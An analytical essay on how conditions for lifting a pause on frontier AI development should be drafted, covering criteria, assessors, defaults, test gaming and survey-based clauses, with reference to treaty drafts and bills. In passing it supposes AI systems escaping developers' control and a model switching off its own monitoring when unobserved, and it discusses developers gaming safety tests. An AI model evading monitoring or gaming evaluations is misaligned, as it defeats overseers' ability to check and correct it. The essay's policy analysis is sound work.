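# What makes a good condition for lifting a pause on AI development

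## What a release condition is and what it consists of

A pause on AI development is a stop or a cap on building AI systems beyond some level. It may be binding, like a statute or treaty, or voluntary, like an agreement among companies. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have repeatedly proposed such pauses, mostly because they fear that developers will lose control of very capable systems or that people will use those systems to cause large-scale harm. Few of them want a pause to be permanent. They name, with varying care, a release condition, the circumstance in which the pause should loosen or end. Examples include scientists agreeing that the technology is safe, a regulator starting work, or a set date arriving.

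### What a pause holds back, and why it usually has an end

Many proposals cap training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the best-known call for a pause, explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that compute is used because most researchers consider it a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system will be. But the proxy is loose, and Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap does not halt development, because better training data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under it.

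A pause can also cover more than training. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that once a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, developers stop training it and similar models, stop deploying them, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett were less certain about halting the research itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would stop companies from building or upgrading the facilities that house AI hardware.

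Most proposals exempt a good deal of AI work from the pause. The Future of Life Institute did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, saw wide agreement that a ban would not cover current systems, academic work on current models, or safety research that does not involve building dangerous systems. These exemptions also affect how the pause can end, because whatever has to happen before release must come from work that the pause still permits.

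Broad restrictions forgo the benefits of more advanced AI, which Finke takes to be why most proposals envisage an end to them. Restrictions that rely on a proxy for danger also need a way to be relaxed. A compute cap, for example, applies to every large training run, harmless or not, so somebody must be able to raise it if large runs stop being a sign of danger. A ban on dangerous systems themselves could in principle stand indefinitely. Finke's examples are systems that can replicate themselves autonomously or carry out cyberattacks at a given level of capability, but nobody yet has definitions of such capabilities that would withstand determined efforts to get round them. Some authors want certain levels of AI never to exist, and their proposals have no release condition.

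### One clause, taken apart

The simplest release condition has the form "no training run above X until body Y finds Z". Suppose that a treaty fills it in as follows:

> No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁷ operations until the Safety Board finds that developers can control the systems that such runs produce.

This looks complete, and a conference could probably sign it. It settles less than it seems to.

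The criterion is what must be true for the condition to be met, here that developers can control the systems. If the treaty had left it out and said only "until the Safety Board approves", the parties would argue about what the pause was for. One government joined because it feared systems acting on their own, another because of engineered pandemics, and a third because of unemployment. When the time came to lift the pause, each could say that its concern remained. Finke makes the same point about treaties generally, that signatories must agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on limiting it.

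Evidence shows whether the criterion has been met. The invented clause doesn't say what evidence is required, so a developer could submit its own test results as sufficient while critics demanded tests by outsiders, and both would be reading the clause correctly. They would disagree about the burden of proof and what kind of test counts. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a model which has failed one set of evaluations (tests for dangerous capabilities) may have to pass a harder and more varied set before work resumes. They also expect the judgement to consider social and organisational factors, which test scores don't capture.

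The assessor is the person or body that judges whether the criterion holds. If the clause did not name the Safety Board, a company could announce that developers now have control, a rival government could deny it, and neither would have the standing to settle the question. Alaga and Schuett list four candidates for assessor: each developer for itself, the developers together, a shared auditor, or a regulator. They warn that without a legal duty or a commitment, the other developers will probably want to restart sooner than the one whose model caused the stop.

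The decider is the person or body whose act lifts the pause, and the invented clause doesn't name one. The Board's finding might lift the cap by itself, or it might be only advice, in which case the parties must still vote. A government that dislikes the finding will say it is only advice, and the argument will then be about who holds power under the treaty, not about AI safety. In the version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that rests on law, the auditor recommends and the regulator decides. In their shared-auditor version, the auditor does both.

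The default is what happens to the pause if nobody makes a decision, for example because the Board deadlocks or is never funded. If the cap applies "until" the Board finds that developers have control, then read literally, it stays in force indefinitely. If it applies "for five years, unless the Board finds that developers still lack control", it ends after five years. The wording therefore determines which side benefits from delay, and the other side will insist that the drafters cannot have meant what they wrote.

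The last part of a release condition is the scope of what it releases. The Board may have examined only one company's control methods on one kind of model, so the text should state whether its finding releases that company or all of them, and whether it permits runs of any size or only runs a little above the old cap. If the treaty also froze certain research, the text should state whether that freeze ends too. Otherwise, the company that satisfied the Board will argue that the finding covers only itself, and its competitors will argue that it covers them as well.

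The 10²⁷ cap is part of the restriction, but it also affects the release condition. Because data and algorithms keep improving, a run just under the cap in the fifth year may produce a system that would have required a much larger run in the first. The phrase "the systems that such runs produce" will by then refer to different systems, so the Board will be answering a different question from the one the parties had in mind when they signed.

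### Loosening, ending, starting and leaving

A pause can be lifted in stages. Finke, who mainly considers a compute cap, envisages a series of gradual increases, each with its own condition. A relaxation loosens the limit by a step, and a termination ends it. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation, since a high enough cap restricts nobody. But a mistaken relaxation leaves a limit in place, and usually an institution to enforce it or tighten it again, while a mistaken termination may leave neither. Rules can also be relaxed by type of system. Manheim expected a moratorium on each type of dangerous development to be indefinite, with experts gradually building a consensus that certain types of system are safe enough for the rules in that domain to loosen.

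A trigger is the fact that starts a pause. It is easy to confuse with the release condition, which ends one, because both are often test results. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a model crosses a danger threshold when it fails a set of evaluations, and work resumes when it reaches a safety threshold. They call the two thresholds essentially two sides of the same coin, but suggest that the safety threshold might be higher. A gap is useful because, with a single threshold, a developer whose model had narrowly failed could make a small adjustment, narrowly pass, and restart with the danger hardly changed. Many proposals have no trigger and would start the pause immediately, and a proposal with a carefully drafted trigger may still not have considered how the pause would end.

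Withdrawal lets one state leave an agreement without showing that the danger has passed, while the agreement continues for the rest. Finke notes that parties may want to exit either because an agreement has achieved its purpose or even though it has not. Release conditions deal with the first situation, but the treaties Finke surveyed (on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer) deal mainly with the second. None of them specifies criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Anyone drafting an AI pause therefore has many withdrawal clauses to use as models but very few release conditions.

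### From an open letter to bills and draft treaties

The modern debate began on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wrote that powerful AI should be built only once "we are confident" that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

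Those elements could form a release condition, but the letter does not combine them into one. Six months is the pause's minimum length, so it does not determine when the pause ends. The text does not say that the confidence or the protocols would end the pause, and it is unclear whose confidence "we" refers to. The letter therefore has something like a criterion, but it does not say who would assess whether the criterion is met, who would decide to lift the pause, or what would happen by default. Alongside the protocols, the letter called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability rules and other measures, and nine days later the Future of Life Institute conceded that such measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". When the six months were up, the organisation published a statement titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*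 (2023), although the letter had set no expiry date.

That autumn David Manheim wrote that there was no concrete proposal for a pause that he could support, because "we don't have clear criteria", the necessary actors had not agreed, and nobody could monitor or enforce a deal. His complaint covered the whole design of a pause, including which models to ban as well as how it would end. He argued that technology would quickly outpace any fixed policy, so a moratorium needs a body with the authority to make decisions as it goes. He wanted countries to pass laws that would ban, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. This plan makes the regulator the judge but leaves what it should look for to later negotiation.

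Later proposals are more explicit. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published the same year, as Finke quotes it, would make its end depend on agreement that alignment methods (ways to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) work, on strong controls against misuse and proliferation, and on a globally monitored development project. The Senate's data centre bill would continue its halt until Congress passes laws with specified contents, including a provision that expressly ends the halt. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and separately pause advanced development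 until a new federal department has issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar floated a "skinny bill" against AI that iteratively designs and builds better AI. Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it.

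Finke wrote in July 2026 that the mechanism for weakening or ending an agreement "has received little attention", since early work in the field naturally concentrated on the restrictions. Finke adds that some people see the lack of consensus on how an agreement should end as an obstacle to reaching one at all. That seems plausible, because a government deciding whether to accept a cap will want to know how the cap could be lifted.

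Whether a release condition is workable depends on seven properties:

- Accuracy is how closely meeting the condition tracks the danger having passed. Poor accuracy leads to false release (lifting the pause while the danger remains) or false retention (keeping it after the danger has gone).
- Specificity is how far the wording settles in advance which facts would meet the condition.
- Verifiability is whether parties who distrust each other can establish that those facts hold.
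- Resistance to capture is how hard it is for an interested group to steer the wording, the evidence, the assessor or the decider, towards early release or endless delay.
- Stability is how hard it is to rewrite the condition while the pause is in force.
- Attainability is whether effort that the pause itself permits could ever meet the condition.
- A sound default is an acceptable result if nobody decides anything.

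## Accuracy: whether meeting the condition means the danger has passed

A perfectly accurate release condition would be met if, and only if, the danger had passed. Real conditions sometimes cause false release (lifting the pause too soon) and sometimes false retention (keeping it too long). Suppose the pause lifts "when the leading developer declares its systems safe". That developer wants to resume, so most errors will be false releases. If the pause lifts only "when no qualified expert objects", most errors will be false retentions, because some expert will almost always object.

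A catastrophe would reveal a false release (lifting the pause while the danger remains), perhaps too late for anyone to undo it. A false retention (keeping the pause after the danger has passed) produces no such event, but it deprives people of benefits, and that loss can be large. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might prevent many of these deaths.

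People who would rather keep a pause too long than lift it too early often argue that the first mistake can be corrected the following year, whereas the second may be final. Bostrom doubts that the correction would come. If the people with influence over the decision are never very old or very sick, they will always have personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and after that a new cohort will have its own reasons. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this usually, but is more worried where an international body has broad discretion over timing. A global pause could well create such a body.

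### What a criterion can measure

Nobody can observe the danger directly, so a condition has to measure something correlated with it. Proposals for a pause use four such proxies: how a system behaves, what people know, which institutions exist, and how much time has passed.

A criterion about behaviour might require that a model refuses to help build weapons, or that two years pass without a serious AI accident. Meeting it is good evidence about the systems people observe, but during a pause those are the permitted systems, and the worry is about the forbidden ones. Finke therefore treats a period without incidents as weak evidence for relaxing the restrictions, since safety under them may not continue without them. A system may also behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

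If researchers understood why a training method produces obedient systems, they could predict something about the next system before anyone built it. But a company may know a safe method and skip it because it is slow or expensive, so a condition about what researchers know can be met even when the next system is dangerous.

Institutions are easier to observe than knowledge, since anyone can tell whether a regulator is operating. But they are weaker evidence that the danger has passed, because a regulator reduces the danger only if it knows what to require and has the power to require it. Elapsed time is even weaker evidence, because the danger passes only if something happens during the pause to remove it. Finke expects developers who are confident that a pause will lapse to spend it preparing to expand.

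Finke grades conditions for accuracy, giving "high" to progress in safety research and in society's resilience, "medium" to a global development project and an absence of incidents, and "low" to a fixed time limit. These are one author's qualitative judgements, and the high grade holds only if someone can find a good way to measure the progress, which Finke calls an open problem.

### Consensus, controls and a global project

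The draft treaty mentioned earlier shows how these kinds of criterion work in combination. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, for decades if necessary. They suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

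- a strong alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems;
- an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI means artificial superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI development project that "proceeds with due caution".

The paper leaves the details of these criteria open to debate. It lists them in its explanation of the treaty, but the draft article on duration gives the agreement unlimited duration and does not mention them, so they are candidate criteria rather than a finished clause.

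The record and the consensus both measure knowledge, but requiring both is better than requiring either alone because they guard against different mistakes. Experts might agree on a theory that nobody has tried, or researchers might build up a long record on problems that happened to be easy. But the record would come from systems that the treaty permits, and Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people could not recover from a failure. The first system above the old cap could therefore escape control even if the record were excellent and the consensus sincere.

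One way to narrow the gap is to ask experts about the danger itself. Finke considers a council that would estimate the likelihood of catastrophe with and without the agreement. The estimate would be only as accurate as the council's judgement, which governments might not share. The council could instead certify solutions to a list of specific research problems, but the list might omit the problem that matters. Finke does not regard any of the research goals sketched in the paper as sufficient by itself.

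Controls on misuse and proliferation address a different danger, that a terrorist or hostile state obtains a system that works as its user intends. They give no assurance about a system that nobody can control. Finke thinks the global project would reduce risk only indirectly. Competing companies say they cannot slow down without being overtaken, and a single project would free them from that pressure. But the project would still have to decide when it was safe to proceed, so requiring "due caution" leaves open the question the condition was supposed to answer.

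Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, concentration of power or geopolitical instability before they lift the restrictions. Each added requirement rules out one way of lifting the pause too early but creates a way of keeping it too long. If researchers solve alignment while mass unemployment still threatens, governments that joined for different reasons will disagree about whether continuing the pause is an error, and the condition can't be accurate for all of them unless the treaty settles what the pause is for.

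The listed conditions also don't cover the possibility that leaders might lift the pause because keeping it had become more dangerous than lifting it, even though nobody had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

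### When the rules exist and the danger remains

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies mainly on institutions. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar would keep the pause until the new department is operating and has adopted both clear rules and a procedure for reviewing models, "to ensure safe and secure development and deployment". This condition requires slightly more than publishing safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

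Suppose that Congress passes it anyway, and the new department publishes its rules eighteen months after opening. The condition now appears to be met, but whether the danger has passed depends on what the rules require. A department can require only what somebody knows how to do, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. So the rules might require companies to run the available tests and file the results. Bostrom warns that this sort of regulation can become "safety theater", in which compliance crowds out work that would reduce the risk.

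If "to ensure" describes only the purpose of the rules, any clear set of rules ends the pause. If it is part of the criterion, somebody has to judge whether the rules do ensure safety, so the condition is partly about knowledge. The official title of the U.S. Senate's data centre bill has a similar ambiguity. Under it, the moratorium would last until Congress enacts legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and Congress can pass a law with that aim without achieving it.

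Institutional criteria can also keep a pause in place after the danger has passed. If Congress never funded the department, or companies tied up its rules in court, the pause would continue no matter how safe AI had become.

Supporters of the bill can reasonably reply to the worry about false release that the pause only has to last until someone has the power to refuse dangerous systems, and that the safety work happens afterwards, case by case. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would have to make companies submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The permanent ban on superintelligence would also continue. Reason, which opposes the bill, notes that the ban extends to any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own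 account of current models, the ban would already cover systems that the leading laboratories have today. If that reading is right, publishing the rules would formally end the pause but allow little of the work it had stopped.

This reply mostly succeeds, but it moves the problem of accuracy to the approvals. The department would need a criterion for each approval, and the risk of a mistake would grow with the number of approvals. If each one had an independent 1% chance of letting through a catastrophic system, the chance of at least one such mistake in a hundred approvals would be 63%. A company also applies for final approval when it already has the system, but Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous one, because governments would then have to control its use as well as further training. The reply therefore works best if the department's staff can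 recognise a dangerous plan and reject it before training starts.

### People will aim at the criterion

Danger is hard to measure, so any criterion is only loosely linked to it. The link weakens further once people have a reason to meet the criterion. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people rely on it for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Schools that teach to the test are a more familiar example. Exam results reflect learning fairly well until a school's funding depends on them. Then teachers drill pupils in exam questions, and results rise faster than learning.

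A release condition for AI would lead companies to spend very large sums on such an effort. Finke expects companies with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard at satisfying the condition, whatever it was meant to achieve. If the criterion is a test, they will train their models on similar tests. If it is expert consensus, they will fund research where agreement looks closest. If it is the existence of rules, they will lobby for rules soon and care less about their content. None of this has to be dishonest. When a developer carefully fixes every fault a test finds but looks for no others, passing the test becomes weaker evidence of safety.

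Opponents of lifting the pause can also try to keep a condition from being met. Finke suggests that an actor who wanted to keep the restrictions might deliberately cause AI incidents if the pause could end only after a period without them. Less drastically, opponents could fund dissent wherever consensus was forming, or challenge every draft rule in court. So the drafters cannot judge a criterion by how well it tracked danger before the end of the pause depended on it.

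### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being safe before it is tested, and the test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 180 of the 200 safe ones pass, and so do 80 of the 800 unsafe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 69% chance of being safe (180 out of 260). That chance falls quickly if gaming lets more unsafe systems pass.

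Now suppose that gaming raises the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe systems that pass, from 10% to 40%. A developer could do this just by submitting five variants of an unsafe system. If each variant has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. The test would look the same as before but lose most of its value, because at a 40% false-pass rate, 320 unsafe systems pass alongside the 180 safe ones, and a system that passes has only a 36% chance of being safe.

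Interference by opponents has a milder effect in this example. In the original test, a system that fails has a 3% chance of being safe. If opponents halve the pass rate for safe systems, from 90% to 45%, that chance rises to 13%. A system that fails is still probably dangerous, but the test now holds back more than half of the safe systems.

Is 69% enough to lift a pause? That depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *D* the cost of waiting when it is safe, and *L* the loss from a false release. A simplified rule is then:

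> release when *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

The left side is the expected loss from continuing the pause, and the right side is the expected loss from ending it. The inequality holds when the odds of safety, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed *L*/*D*. If a false release would be 1,000 times as bad as waiting, *p* must be above 99.9%. The table shows what a single pass can justify, assuming a 20% chance of safety before the test and a test that passes 90% of safe systems.

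| False-pass rate | Chance of safety after a pass | Release is justified if *L* is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 0.56 × *D* |
| 10% | 69% | 2.25 × *D* |
| 1% | 96% | 22.5 × *D* |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 225 × *D* |
| 1 in 4,400 | 99.9% | about 1,000 × *D* |

A false-pass rate below about 1 in 4,400 is very hard to achieve and almost impossible to demonstrate. An assessor would have to run the test on more than 13,000 systems known to be unsafe, without passing any of them, to establish that rate with 95% confidence. No single test of this kind can justify a release when the stakes are this high. Several pieces of evidence together might, if they don't all fail for the same reason. A relaxation that raises the cap by one step may expose the world to a much smaller loss than a termination would. If *L* were only 20 times *D*, a false-pass rate of 1% would be good enough.

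The rule simplifies by treating systems as either safe or unsafe. It also treats *D* and *L* as fixed numbers that everyone agrees on, but an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old may value a delay differently. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A later release could also be riskier than an early one. Bostrom notes that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends.

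Most importantly, the rule leaves out what people might learn by waiting. If another year of research would show whether the system is safe, that is a strong reason to wait even when *p* is fairly high. But a year in which nobody learns anything has only downsides, because people will then face the same decision with the same *p*.

### Whether waiting brings knowledge

Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence show how much this matters. The simplest assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, that safe superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy whenever the chance of disaster is below 97%. In the release rule, *D* is 1,360 years and *L* is 40, so *L*/*D* is 0.03 instead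 of 1,000. With that ratio, the 20% chance of safety from the earlier example would justify release without any test.

That result depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and *L* would be far larger if it included everyone who might live in the future. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

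The result also depends on comparing an immediate launch with never launching. Suppose instead that one more year would reveal for certain whether the system was safe, and that people would launch it only if it was. On the same figures, the delay lowers life expectancy by about 34 years if the system is safe, because roughly 2.5% of people die in the meantime and lose 1,400 years each. Launching an unsafe system still lowers it by 40 years. An immediate launch is then better than waiting only if the chance of safety is above 54%, up from 3%.

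In reality, knowledge would arrive gradually. Bostrom's next model lets the risk of disaster fall by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is

> *t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p*₀ is the risk at the outset, *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the present death rate, and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch. If the logarithm comes out at zero or below, the best time is now. With an initial risk of 80%, the formula recommends launching immediately if research reduces the risk by only 0.1% a year, since waiting achieves almost nothing. At 5% a year it recommends waiting 18 years, and at 90% a year less than two, because research finishes most of the job quickly. The longest waits therefore come with fairly slow progress. The 18-year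 wait would end with a launch that still had a 32% chance of killing everyone, which shows how much risk this way of counting will accept.

Experts disagree about how fast research would go during a pause. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after very capable systems exist, because researchers could then study the systems and use them in their work. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier. They think the first such systems are unlikely to be trustworthy or safe to use against their will, and that relying on them for alignment research would be an irresponsible gamble. If Bostrom is right, a pause that forbids building the systems will produce knowledge slowly, and the condition for lifting it may take a long time to meet. But his faster way of learning could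 itself cause the catastrophe if Scher and colleagues are right. Neither side has direct evidence, since the systems are hypothetical and the rates of progress in Bostrom's models are assumptions.

The part of Bostrom's work most relevant to release conditions adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts out considering risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. A new test takes place whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of, say, 20% fails with a probability of 20%. Such a test can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but it helps distinguish very low risks from very high ones. Taken alone, one pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which works better than deciding without test results.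 Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change their decision.

That favours a release condition that responds to evidence over one that names a date. But in the model, a system's chance of passing a test depends only on how dangerous it is. If developers learned to pass the tests without making their systems safer, a pass would be weaker evidence of safety, and a policy that still gave it the same weight would allow launch too early.

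## Specificity: whether the wording settles what would count

A release condition is specific if people who agree on every relevant fact would also agree on whether it has been met. It is verifiable if people could establish those facts, and a condition can have either property without the other.

Suppose a pause ends "when fewer than one in 10,000 copies of a model would switch off their own monitoring if nobody could notice". The wording leaves little to argue about, but nobody can check whether the condition has been met, because watching for the behaviour makes it noticeable. Now suppose a pause ends "when the leading developers have published adequate safety plans". Anyone can read the plans, but two governments could agree on what every sentence says and still disagree about whether the plans are adequate. Whoever has the final say on adequacy then decides when the pause ends.

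### Rules and standards

Legislators face a similar choice when they write a law. They can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which lawyers call a rule, or ban driving at an unreasonable speed, which lawyers call a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges whether a particular driver was going too fast.

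Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to decide in advance how to handle situations that may never arise. A rule still saves work overall when the same question comes up thousands of times, because under a standard each driver must guess what a court would think and each court must work out the answer afresh. A standard takes less work when the question comes up rarely or differs each time.

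Developers and governments would use the condition for ending an AI pause long before anyone applied it, because they would spend the pause choosing which research to fund. This is a reason to make the condition specific, even if the question of ending the pause comes up only once and somebody could interpret a vaguer phrase later, when people know more. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when it is easier to find out what the rule requires. Under a standard like "adequately safe", a company might spend ten years showing that its systems obey instructions, then learn that the assessor wanted proof that they cannot copy themselves. A standard also needs a judge whose interpretation the parties will accept, and rival states under a treaty may have no equivalent of a country's courts.

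A simple rule fails by covering the wrong cases. A speed limit catches a safe driver on an empty road and permits a dangerous one in fog. Kaplow points out that this depends partly on how detailed the law is, which is separate from when its content is decided. A rule could set a lower limit for fog, and a court could apply a standard crudely. A release condition with twenty detailed tests and exceptions would likewise still be a rule, but negotiators would have to agree on all twenty before signing.

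Drafters can also combine the two forms. The U.S. Senate's data centre bill would cover any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. It would also cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale". The numerical thresholds decide the ordinary cases, and the looser phrase covers a company that builds a 19-megawatt site to avoid them.

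The bill's release condition is much less precise than its restriction. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring, among other things, that AI products are "safe and effective" and that new data centres do not worsen climate change. The moment of release would be clear because one of those laws must expressly end the halt, but this leaves Congress to judge whether its own laws achieve everything else on the list.

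### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement consists almost entirely of standards. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full text, a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place at least until the work has "strong public buy-in" and scientists have reached a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably".

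The sentence requires that the prohibition be "not lifted before" both things exist, which makes them necessary for lifting it but doesn't oblige anyone to lift it once they exist. The scientists must agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which is a prediction about particular people and harder to establish than that they *could*. The definition of superintelligence also varies. Hardin's announcement describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the note accompanying the statement says "essentially all". Sanders and Casar would ban systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Scientists might well agree that a system meeting one of these definitions is safe and disagree about a system meeting another.

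The best-known criticism came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball argued that any version precise enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. Ball also objected to the release condition. He would have stayed silent if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody proved safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. He had imagined that the condition was a compromise to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball.

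The statement's defenders replied that it was never meant to be a law. The blogger Scott Alexander thought people could first establish that they share a goal and then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, compared it with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Lawmakers could define "child" by age, which is recorded for almost everyone, but there is no similar number for "safely and controllably".

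Still, the defenders are right that a one-sentence statement can't contain a finished legal clause, and that a longer one would have attracted fewer signatures. A harder test is whether people define the statement's conditions when they draft a law. The Senate's data centre bill quotes the statement among its findings, but its release condition mentions neither scientific consensus nor public support. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of how the prohibition could look in practice, but they list "established consensus" as a possible condition without defining it. Both drafts describe the restriction in detail but do not clarify the statement's conditions for lifting it.

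### Turning the two phrases into a clause

A drafter who wanted to keep the statement's test could write something like this:

> The prohibition ends when, in two consecutive annual surveys,
>
> (a) at least 80% of researchers on the Register, and at least 80% of the safety specialists among them, put the risk that carrying out the Plan would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control below 1%; and
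>
> (b) at least 65% of adults in every party to the treaty answer yes to the question "Should the Plan go ahead?"

The Register might list everyone who has published three papers at named AI conferences in the past five years. The Plan would be a public document stating who will build the system, where, by what methods and under whose supervision. The clause needs the Plan because respondents can't predict whether a project "will" be safe without knowing which project it is.

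The result of a survey depends on who answers it. Suppose the Register has 5,500 names, 500 of them safety specialists. If 90% of the other researchers put the risk below 1% but only 40% of the specialists do, the overall share is 85%. A clause that required only 80% overall would then end the prohibition even though most of the specialists disagreed. Requiring 80% of the specialists as well would prevent this. But people often choose to specialise in safety because they are already worried, so critics could say that the extra requirement gives the most pessimistic group a veto. The clause would also need a minimum response rate, because if only a fifth of the Register replied, 80% of the replies would represent just 16% of the researchers.

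Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They present this as a sign of how seriously the field takes the danger. But about 62% put the chance below 10%, so a clause that required only 60% of researchers to do so would have been satisfied two years before the statement appeared. Even the 1% in the invented clause may be too high. If a false release would be 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the release rule given earlier requires a risk below 0.1%.

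The public's answers depend just as heavily on the question. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Neither figure shows how many would want superintelligence once scientists did agree. Polls about editing babies' genes show how much the choice of question can matter. *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases* (Macintosh, 2022) describes a 2020 poll in which 66% of Americans approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, and 66% also called scientific research into gene editing a misuse of technology. With a 65% threshold, the first question would have shown strong support for the technology and the second strong opposition.

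Frequent surveys give a condition more chances to be met by luck. If true support is 64%, a random poll of 2,000 people has roughly an 18% chance of showing 65% or more. Over five annual polls, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Requiring two successes in a row cuts this to about 11%, but it also delays meeting the condition by at least a year when support really is high enough.

**Countries may disagree.** The invented clause requires 65% in every party, so the most sceptical country can keep the prohibition in place for all the others. Pooling the results would instead let a large country outvote a smaller one. If 80% of people approve in a country of 1.4 billion and 40% approve in a country of 340 million, the pooled figure is 72%, although most people in the smaller country do not approve. Letting each country lift the prohibition for itself works for a technology whose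 effects stay mostly within its borders, but it would make little sense for superintelligence, because a country that kept its ban would share the danger from one that didn't.

The clause is now specific enough that a court could usually apply it, but some disputes would remain. Respondents would still have to interpret "a permanent loss of human control". If people gradually and willingly handed most decisions to AI, researchers would disagree about whether that counted as losing control. Developers would surely amend the Plan as they learned more, and the parties would then argue about which amendments required a new survey. The Register could also go out of date if a new field produced the most relevant experts.

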